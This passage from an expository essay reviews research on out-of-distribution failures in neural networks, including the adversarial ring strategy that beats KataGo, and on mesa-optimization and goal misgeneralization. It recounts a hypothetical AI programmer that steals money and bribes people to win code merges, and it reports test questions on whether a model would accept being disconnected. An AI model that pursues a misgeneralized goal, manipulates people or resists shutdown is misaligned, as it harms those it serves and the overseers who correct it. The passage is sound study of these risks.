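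Even where accuracy on shifted data rises linearly with in-distribution accuracy, models with higher in-distribution accuracy can do worse on large groups of shifted examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models on each of several datasets and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. They then searched for such groups and checked the result on models they had left out of the search.

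One of their tasks was to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The models' accuracy on all 71,433 X-rays from a hospital system absent from training had a correlation of 0.86 with their in-distribution accuracy. On a subset of 55,000 of these X-rays, the correlation was −0.60.

The overall trend can be positive even when the trend on most of the images is negative. Suppose a new model is 1 percentage point less accurate than an old one on three quarters of the images and 10 points more accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 1.75 points higher, so the line correctly ranks it above the old model, but it is less accurate for most patients.

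Three checks count against the possibility that a search through so many examples found the negative correlation by chance. The effect appeared in models that the search had not used, including models of entirely different designs. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the method was not just selecting difficult images. But the size of the effect varied greatly. In a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6 per cent of the shifted examples.

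Salaudeen and colleagues found no negative correlation in models that link images and text and had no special training on these tasks. They caution against taking this as evidence that such models avoid shortcuts, because the test images may all have been new to the models or may all have been in their training data.

Other forecasting methods have trouble with the same kind of shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that estimate a network's accuracy on new data without using the correct answers. The methods failed on groups of examples in which a misleading feature was strongly associated with the answer. Five of them worked much better when the groups were different categories of object, so the small size of the groups does not by itself explain the failure.

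Experiments on language models also give mixed results. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, on questions with increasingly severe alterations. The models' accuracy fell gradually and their ranking stayed the same until the most severe level, which included questions based on impossible premises. All four models answered nearly all of those questions incorrectly. An evaluator extrapolating from the milder alterations would have missed this drop, but could have predicted it for the other models after trying a few such questions on one.

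*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) finds that even rewording questions without changing their meaning can alter the ranking of 23 language models. Replacing words hurt performance more than rearranging sentences. Larger models were more fragile on a test of general knowledge but less fragile on two other tests, so a model's size doesn't reliably predict how fragile it will be.

### One hundred training runs of BERT

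The points on the line usually represent different kinds of model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested how much networks differ when they are built and trained almost identically. They started with 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained each one further on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task was to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

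All 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MNLI examples held back from training. Of the 9,815 examples, they all got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. One network's failures on familiar kinds of sentences are therefore a good guide to another's.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that some of them had built to defeat shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. HANS includes pairs like this one:

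- The doctor visited the lawyer.
- The lawyer visited the doctor.

A sentence doesn't imply a version with its words swapped to change the meaning, but a network that relies on shared words will answer that it does. Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Results also varied widely on most other kinds of sentence pair with matching words but different meanings.

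| Why the shared words are misleading | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| A phrase such as "by the manager" separates subject and verb | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| One sentence contains a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| One sentence joins two nouns with "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The first sentence is passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

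The networks' accuracy on these five kinds combined ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. Every network scored at least 93 per cent when the shortcut gave the right answer.

Someone who knew about the shortcut could have predicted the failures on passive sentences for any of the 100 networks, but would have had much more trouble predicting the results on the swaps, because the networks relied on the shortcut to very different degrees. These differences didn't show up in their MNLI scores. The only way to find out how a network handled the swaps was to test it, as with the addition networks whose random seeds affected how they handled longer sums.

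McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can settle on many solutions that fit the data equally well, so small random differences determine which one a network learns. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, note that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the training examples contradict the shortcut, so relying on it barely hurts a network's performance in training.

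Bandel and colleagues found that larger models and longer training reduce this reliance. They compared models after one pass through the training data and after six. RoBERTa-large, a later and larger relative of BERT, ended with 99.6 per cent accuracy on pairs where the word-overlap shortcut works and 92.4 per cent on pairs where it fails. It scored 89.3 per cent on ordinary examples, less than 5 points above the smaller BERT.

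With longer training, the smaller BERT largely stopped using the shortcut but did not learn a reliable replacement. Its accuracy rose from 3.6 to 43.5 per cent on the pairs where the shortcut fails, but fell from 97.3 to 62.0 per cent on the pairs where it works. The average of the two final accuracies is about 53 per cent, close to guessing.

A good score on HANS also doesn't guarantee good results on other unfamiliar data. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained two families of language models, with up to 32 billion weights, on small samples of sentence pairs and tested them on seven other collections, including HANS. At each stage of training, they calculated how far the model's score on each collection was above or below the score expected from its in-distribution performance. They checked whether a model that did better than expected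 on one collection also did so on another.

The study found no consistent pattern in how results on different unfamiliar collections were related. Results on the same two collections could be positively related for one model and negatively related for another, and larger models were no more consistent. One model scored 86.0 per cent on one unfamiliar collection and 49.7 per cent, about the level of guessing, on another. The study covers a single task, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test examples before. Even so, an evaluator who tests only one kind of shift has little basis for predicting results on the others.

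### Taxi routes with detours

A network can also perform almost perfectly and then fail when something interrupts its usual behaviour. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, the network produces a route one move at a time. A route is valid if every move follows a real street and the last one reaches the destination.

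The researchers used three kinds of training routes: shortest paths, shortest paths with some random variation, and random walks through the streets. As the trained networks produced new routes, the researchers overrode each move with a fixed probability and substituted a random legal one, much as a closed road might force a driver to turn. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

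| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with variation | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| A correct map (for comparison) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move, a route with 40 moves would have a one-in-three chance of containing any detours. If the routes were about that long, a single forced detour was often enough to make the network trained on shortest paths fail.

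A program with a correct map and a search procedure would handle the detours easily, because it could plan a new route from wherever it was. The three networks scored almost the same without detours, so nobody could have predicted from those scores which would recover. Training on random walks exposed networks to many more unusual positions, and again more varied training data went with better results on unfamiliar inputs.

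Vafa and colleagues also tested the networks' knowledge of the streets without forcing detours. Researchers have since reused their tests, and *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes one of them. This test takes two partial routes and finds a continuation that the streets allow after only one of them. A network with a correct map should give that continuation a probability above 1 per cent after that route and below 1 per cent after the other. Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on their tests also coped better with detours, which suggests that testers can detect the weakness before a detour exposes it.

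*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a more recent study, examines the internals of such a network and reports a test on 10,000 new journeys. At each step, with a probability of 75 per cent, the researchers forced the network to make the legal move it rated least likely, choosing only from moves that still let it reach the destination in time. The network stopped at the right place in 63.6 per cent of journeys, made an illegal move in 25.6 per cent and stopped elsewhere in 10.7 per cent.

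The study links the failures to weak or noisy updates of the network's internal record of its position. Editing that record helped the network recover. The updates were not distinctly weaker right after a forced move, so knowing where the detours occur would not be enough to predict exactly where the network will go wrong.

These results suggest that the network keeps track of its position by a fairly regular method that sometimes fails, rather than by a collection of unrelated rules about streets. This evidence comes from one network, and Vafa and colleagues' networks trained on shortest paths may have failed for other reasons.

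### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict planets' future positions accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force acting on a planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The formulas they found did not resemble this law and changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

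The researchers concluded that the network behaved as though it had learned heuristics specific to its original task. However, a network can predict an orbit without calculating forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network might use a similarly general description. The experiment therefore shows that learning to predict orbits accurately did not prepare the network for a related task, but it is weaker evidence that the orbit predictions come from many separate rules.

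### Beating superhuman Go programs

The clearest case of a hidden fault in a very capable system comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a freely available program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, plays far better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary learned by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo.

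The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not a strong player in the ordinary sense. Its most effective strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

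KataGo still had the fault after learning from millions of games against itself. A test against strong human players would probably have missed it too, because they have little reason to build such positions. Finding it took a search aimed at making KataGo lose, but once someone knows the strategy, the failure is easy to predict and repeat.

The obvious response is to train the program on its failures. In 2024, a team that included several of the same researchers tested three defences:

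- training KataGo on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the attack;
- repeatedly training a new adversary and then training KataGo against it;
- replacing the usual network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

Some of these defences worked against the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still won most of their games against every defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring strategy. The repeated training had fixed many examples of the problem but had not given the program a dependable general method for judging whether a ring of stones was in danger.

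### Do heuristic ensembles cause these failures?

All these failures are consistent with heuristic ensembles, because partial rules that work on ordinary inputs would explain both the high scores and the sudden failures. BERT relied on shared words to varying degrees, the route networks depended on staying close to familiar paths, and KataGo misjudged an unusual shape.

But researchers haven't traced the mechanisms of most of these networks in as much detail as those of small arithmetic networks, and other mechanisms can cause the same behaviour. For example, the one-layer addition network follows a short, regular procedure but still fails on sums with long carries. A network may also have the right procedure but track the values it needs unreliably, as the recent study of taxi routes suggests.

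The variation between the 100 BERT networks is weak evidence for the same reason. Training might have produced different collections of partial rules, or similar general procedures that compete with the shortcut to different degrees. To tell these apart, researchers would need to find the components responsible for the failures and check whether the same components handle other sentences correctly.

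Whatever mechanism a network uses, a forecast based on average scores works well when the new inputs don't disturb the features the network relies on. The forecast can fail badly when they do, and an evaluator who doesn't know the mechanism may not know which inputs will disturb those features.

### Scattered faults and systematic errors

Someone who prefers heuristic ensembles could reply that hard-to-predict local faults may do less harm than one systematic error. If a rule fails only on a few unusual inputs, the network remains useful on the rest. A single mistaken procedure can give wrong answers wherever it applies, as the adder that drops every carry does. Scattered errors are also easier to reduce by taking a majority vote among several networks, though voting cannot correct an error they all share. If three networks each make errors independently 10 per cent of the time, their majority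 answer will be wrong at most 2.8 per cent of the time.

This reply is strongest when the errors are independent, and the BERT experiment gives a reason to doubt that they are. All 100 networks got the same 526 ordinary examples wrong, about 5 per cent of the total, so a vote among them could not correct these errors. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, their average accuracy was 19 per cent, and a majority vote would probably be wrong on most of these sentences. Networks that learn from the same data can learn the same shortcut, even if they rely on it to different degrees.

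The harm also depends on how often the inputs that cause failures occur in use, which may differ greatly from how often they occur in a test. KataGo's fault affected a tiny share of ordinary positions, but an opponent who knew about it could create such a position in almost every game. Even without an opponent, rare inputs can become common when a model is used in a new hospital or a road closes.

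A tester may need only a few examples to find a systematic error, provided the test includes the right kind of input. All four language models, for example, failed almost all of the impossible-premise questions. If nobody thinks to test such inputs, the error will affect every case of that kind once the system is in use. The damage could be greatest when the system pursues the wrong goal, because it may then use all its other abilities to achieve it.

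## Can a network that pursues a goal go further wrong?

A classifier that mislabels an unfamiliar image gives one wrong answer, but a network that takes actions can follow its first mistake with many more steps in the same direction. Some researchers therefore argue that a well-organized network could do more harm than a heuristic ensemble.

Researchers call such networks agents and often train them by reinforcement learning. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a reward function scores what happens, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, the reward no longer shapes the agent, and its actions depend on its weights and what it observes. Those weights may lead it to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward in training.

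### Why a search could carry a wrong goal further

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that compares lines of play is an optimizer, but a bottle cap that reliably keeps water in the bottle isn't, because its designer did the searching. Training is also an optimizer, since it searches for weights that score well. The network it produces may run its own search with its own objective, in which case the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer.

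Suppose an agent learns to solve mazes in which every door is red. Two objectives then give the same score for every route:

- 1 for reaching a door, otherwise 0 (the reward in training)
- 1 for reaching something red, otherwise 0

If the agent searches for routes to red things, then in a new maze with blue doors and some red objects elsewhere, it will compare the routes and walk to a red object. It navigates as well as before, but the door plays no part in its choice. An agent that had instead learned a separate rule for each familiar-looking corridor would also miss the door, but it might walk into a wall and stay there rather than effectively do something else.

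The argument is that an agent that uses search works out its actions afresh in each situation, so it stays competent on novel inputs and keeps pursuing its objective, whether or not that objective is the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce a coherent goal, but acknowledge in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. The agent also has to predict what each action will lead to, and it loses its competence if those predictions fail on novel inputs, as any prediction can.

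### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one on novel inputs. The main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The player scores only by reaching the coin, which is worth 10 points. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

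The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

"Move right" and "go to the wall" would both explain this, so the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. But the training method also produces a critic, a second component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and across 950 images they did not clearly depend on whether a coin was present. An evaluator who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

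Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When the coin's position varied within the last fifth of the level during training, their agent could collect coins placed anywhere.

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that failed much more badly. It moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game, gaining points for each correct sphere and losing points for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It kept losing points, although it could observe its score, and did far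 worse than an agent moving at random.

When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that stands still or wanders at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, so losing its competence lowered the agent's score much less than following the wrong partner did. This supports the claim that a wrong goal can do more harm than incompetence, but the difference depends on what the environment penalizes. In CoinRun, for example, an agent scores 0 whether it skips the coin or runs into an enemy.

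### Why these experiments do not reveal a search

Langosco and colleagues identify goal misgeneralization from behaviour. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the route τ that an agent takes. One explanation is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other is that it follows a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if its reward on the new inputs is low and, on average,

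p_goal(τ) > p_rule(τ)

where each side is the probability of the route under that explanation, averaged over many possible goals or rules. The researchers tried this on artificial routes through a 20×20 grid. For routes that led to the goal's old position, the probability of the first explanation was 0.9999. For routes that mostly wandered at random, it was 0.07.

The definition can separate a wrong goal from lost competence, but it does not show what happens inside the network. An agent could produce the CoinRun results by moving right and jumping when something is in the way, and the results with the spheres by staying close to its partner. Neither rule requires the agent to compare plans. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and the definition that Shah and colleagues use doesn't require the network to represent a goal.

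### A mouse with more than one goal

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside another agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent steers a mouse through a maze to reach cheese, which in training was always within the 5×5 squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and in some mazes it reaches neither.

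The researchers tried to predict which way the mouse would go in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 per cent of cases. A formula using three distances was right in 82.4 per cent, which removes a little over a third of the wrong predictions. The distances were the straight line from the corner to the cheese, and both the straight line and the number of steps from the separating square to the cheese.

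The straight-line distance from the separating square to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. This would be odd in an agent that only compared route lengths, because cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away. The effect suggests that the mouse is drawn to cheese that looks close.

The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of values laid over the maze. When they replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the separating square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. Values from a different maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11 per cent. Raising just one of that layer's 32,768 values often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze.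 But this could not send the mouse to every part of the maze, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, and that the context determines which one it pursues. The network could equally be described as a heuristic ensemble whose rules steer the mouse towards different places. Under either description, no single objective predicts where the mouse will go, even though it often walks competently to one place or the other.

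### A network that plans

The best evidence that a network can learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Several research groups have studied a network that runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over from one move to the next. It learned to play by trial and error, without a built-in search procedure or model of the game's rules.

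Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's memory which way a box will next leave each square, if one leaves it at all. Together, these predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples they show, the routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one.

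To test whether the routes guide the player's moves, the researchers built levels with a short way and a long way to the same place, then altered the memory to favour the long way. When they altered the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases. In levels where the choice was which way to push a box, it pushed the box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of a similar size succeeded in only 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, respectively.

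Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism in the weights. As in the mouse network, each channel of the memory is a grid laid over the board. A high value in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will go down. The network builds a route in four steps:

1. It marks likely directions on squares at or next to the boxes and targets.
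2. Small filters extend each marked line square by square, more readily straight ahead than round a turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, and the same filters pass these back along the line, which erases a route that leads nowhere.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers erased what the 59 route-holding channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

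The 2025 paper concludes that mesa-optimizers exist. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), had concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by producing several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. The researchers had looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. The 2025 paper suggests that the channel values themselves are that representation, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network follows the route where they are higher.

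If this network pursues an objective, that objective differs from its reward. The reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but the channel values don't record how long a route is. The network usually chooses shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. Whether the network is searching in Hubinger and colleagues' sense depends on how explicit the objective has to be. It does compare alternative routes, but its choice depends partly on how fast each one grows.

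### Sokoban levels unlike those in training

Bush and colleagues show examples of the network forming routes in levels with extra boxes and targets, levels with no player, and levels where walls appear and disappear during play. This is evidence that the planning can work in unfamiliar conditions, but there are too few examples to tell how often it does.

The unaltered network can't play on larger boards because its final layers only fit the 10×10 boards it trained on. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with classifiers that read the plan, and the network then solved a 13×17 level. In 2025, they got it to solve a 40×40 level after making the filters that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which kept long routes stable. They knew what to adjust because they understood the mechanism. The need for an adjustment also suggests that a network that plans can lose its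 competence on novel inputs, as other networks can.

On boards of the usual size, the network's plans help predict its behaviour. In 2024, the researchers could read box movements from its memory up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also noticed that the player sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. The plan changes 60 per cent faster during these detours, so the network seems to use them to work on its plan before making a move it can't undo.

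In all these experiments, the task was still to push boxes onto targets, so the network had no opportunity to pursue a wrong goal competently. The argument from learned optimization depends on planning and a wrong goal occurring in the same network, but the Sokoban experiments show only the planning, and CoinRun shows a wrong goal without evidence of planning.

### Does training favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to produce a search more often when the situations it has to cover are more varied. In their simplified model, training has a total budget of *P* units of effort and must prepare the network for *N* situations that each need different behaviour. Building a network that can do *x* units of searching for itself costs f(x) of the budget, and training divides the rest among the situations. The effort that goes into each situation is then

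(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose the budget is 1,000 units, and being able to do 20 units of searching in each situation uses 400 of them. With 10 situations, a network that has only ready-made rules gets 100 units for each, while one that also searches gets 60 + 20 = 80. With 100 situations, the network with only rules gets 10 units for each, while the one that also searches gets 6 + 20 = 26.

Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be more compact than a long list of rules. A program that finds a path through any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn in one very long maze. But searching takes time whenever the network runs, so pressure for quick answers favours heuristics worked out in advance. Search may also be harder to learn, because training improves a network in small steps and half a search procedure may be useless. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought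 heuristics were generally the better choice for many networks, because developers used far more computation to train those networks than to run them.

One procedure can often handle every situation, contrary to the model's assumption that each needs its own behaviour. Column addition, for example, handles any sum without comparing alternatives. The maze networks that fill in dead ends are a closer test, because Hubinger and colleagues use pathfinding to illustrate compact search. Dead-end filling is short and general, but it has no objective that ranks routes. Variety and a preference for simplicity may therefore favour general algorithms without favouring search in particular.

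Sokoban fits the prediction better. The network trained on 900,000 varied levels, and its memory lets it keep a plan from one move to the next. Hubinger and colleagues also expected such memory to help. The CoinRun agents lacked it, but both Sokoban groups report signs of planning in a network without this kind of memory, so the memory may not be essential.

### Is search the more dangerous kind?

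Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong objective can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incapable agent can only cause accidents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that improving an agent's ability to predict the results of its actions, a common remedy that normally helps on novel inputs, could make matters worse if the agent's goal is wrong, because the agent will also plan more competently towards that goal.

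Shah and colleagues illustrate the worry with a hypothetical AI programmer that has learned to get people to click "merge" on its code, although its developers wanted it to write good code. At first, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. Once the system is capable enough, it steals money and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues don't expect events to follow this story, but it shows how a search could find ways of pursuing a wrong goal that never occurred in training.

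In one respect, though, an agent with a single objective is easier to predict. An evaluator who knows that the agent in the red-door example searches for red things can predict that it will end up at a red object, but not which route it will take. Deep Blue's programmers could similarly predict a win without knowing the moves. The evaluator can also work out which mazes are risky, because they are the ones where red things and doors are in different places. The evaluator can't predict the mouse's behavior this way, because that would require knowing how strongly each influence acts in each maze.

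This advantage depends on knowing the objective, which good behaviour in training does not reveal. Even after watching the CoinRun agent fail, the researchers needed a test with a passable wall to decide between two explanations. Other objectives might also fit what they saw.

A collection of simple rules can also act coherently in a wide range of situations. Even if the CoinRun agent only moves right and jumps, those rules carried it through many different levels. Following a partner was enough to make an agent do worse than chance. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) suggests that the distinction between real and apparent goals may be misplaced for this reason. A capable system that behaves as though it has the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever its internals represent.

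So the experiments support the claim that a wrong goal can be worse than lost competence, but they don't show that search is the reason. Search plausibly matters more the further the inputs are from training, because rules eventually stop applying, while a search can combine steps that never occurred together before. But the Sokoban networks, the best available test of this idea, needed help to handle much larger levels.

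How often goals misgeneralize in practice is also uncertain. The 2023 review points out that experiments like CoinRun use test inputs very different from the training data, so they are not evidence about more realistic settings. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses the CoinRun example to explain the danger.

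### Noticing a wrong goal in time

An agent might do less harm if it could recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The agent had trained with the coin at the end of the level. During the test, it could hand single moves to an expert agent trained with the coin in varied places.

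Under one of the simple rules for asking, the agent asked for help when the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold set from its training levels. All five rules of this kind worked better than no help, and about equally well. But the agent mostly asked at the wall on the far right, after it had already passed the coin.

The researchers then used Deep-SVDD, a method that learns what familiar observations look like and scores how unusual a new one is. It did better than the simple rules when applied to the agent's internal values, but only barely better when applied to the screen image. For the same number of requests, an agent that asked for help at random moments clearly beat the simple rules and did about as well as Deep-SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests also come early in the level, while there is still time to reach the coin.

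To test whether better timing was possible, they trained two more systems to decide when to ask for help, this time on levels where the coin had moved. Both did far better than asking at random. The one that used the screen image asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that used the agent's internal values asked on 6.1 per cent of steps when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

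This suggests that the agent's internal values contain no information about the coin. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's score hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues' agents did collect the coin slightly more often than they would have by chance, so it may have had some influence on them. If an agent doesn't represent the coin, a detector that reads only the agent's internals cannot detect that the coin has moved. The system that used the screen image could detect this, but it had trained on levels with the coin in new places, and anyone who has such levels can discover the problem by watching the agent play them.

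## Do language models fail consistently or erratically?

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin in level after level, so after seeing it fail once, you could expect it to fail the same way again. Language models are often less consistent. They usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) measured how much of language models' error comes from this inconsistency. The title refers to a 2023 essay in which one of the researchers proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. The essay relied on a survey of 15 people's opinions, in which some ranked animals, AI models, famous people and institutions by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence.

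### Splitting error into bias and variance

The study uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely single answers scatter around that average. The researchers then define

error-incoherence = variance / error

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's total variance over a set of questions by its total error. A value of 0 means that the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time. Statisticians usually apply this formula to many copies of a model from different training runs, but Hägele and colleagues asked one trained model each question repeatedly.

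An answer to a question with four options can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. If the first option is right, the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's four numbers and those of the right answer.

A model that always picks the second option gives (0, 1, 0, 0). Two of the four numbers are off by 1, so the error is 2. Its average answer is the same as each individual answer, so bias² is 2 and variance is 0.

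A model that picks all four options equally often has an average answer of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Its bias² is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. Each pick differs from the average by ¾ in one place and ¼ in the other three, so the variance is also 0.75.

| What the model picks | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All four options equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
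| The right option 90% of the time, otherwise one particular wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Pure guessing has an error-incoherence of only 0.5 because the average of many random guesses is far from the right answer. When error is squared and the model picks a single option each time, a value near 1 requires an average answer that is nearly right. If a model's errors on a question are always the same wrong option, chosen with probability *p*, its error-incoherence on that question is 1 − *p*, which equals its accuracy, so a high value can describe a model that is rarely wrong.

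### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

In summer 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. All of them write out their reasoning before they answer. The tests were:

- GPQA and MMLU, two sets of multiple-choice questions, the first on science and the second on general knowledge;
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result;
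- questions about a model's attitude to its own safety, such as whether it would accept being disconnected.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each set. When they collected 100 answers per question from o3-mini, the averages over all questions stabilized after about 30 answers per question, though the values for a single question may not. For multiple-choice questions, the main results use a version of the formula based on probabilities, but squared error gave the same pattern.

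When the researchers grouped questions by reasoning length, error-incoherence rose with that length for every model and type of task. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the model took. In one extreme case, which they chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched on almost every attempt between two opposite answers about being disconnected.

This result doesn't follow from the definition of error-incoherence, because a model can make more mistakes without making less consistent ones. A model with a false belief repeats the same error, and if a model's wrong answers are all the same option, its error-incoherence falls as it picks that option more often. One commenter on LessWrong called the result trivially obvious, since harder tasks lead to more mistakes, and Hägele and colleagues agree that it may be unsurprising.

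They also compared attempts at the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. They split each question's attempts into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning.

This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. A model may reason for longer on attempts where it is already nearly undecided, and on some questions a long argument may be able to support more wrong answers than a short one. Another result counts against a simple causal explanation. Raising the reasoning budget, the setting that controls how much a model reasons, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

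### The effect of model size

The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the questions. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model in their study, with 32 billion weights, reasoned about them. On the easy questions, larger models were more consistent in their errors. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate in every group, but on the hardest questions their variance fell more slowly than their bias, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

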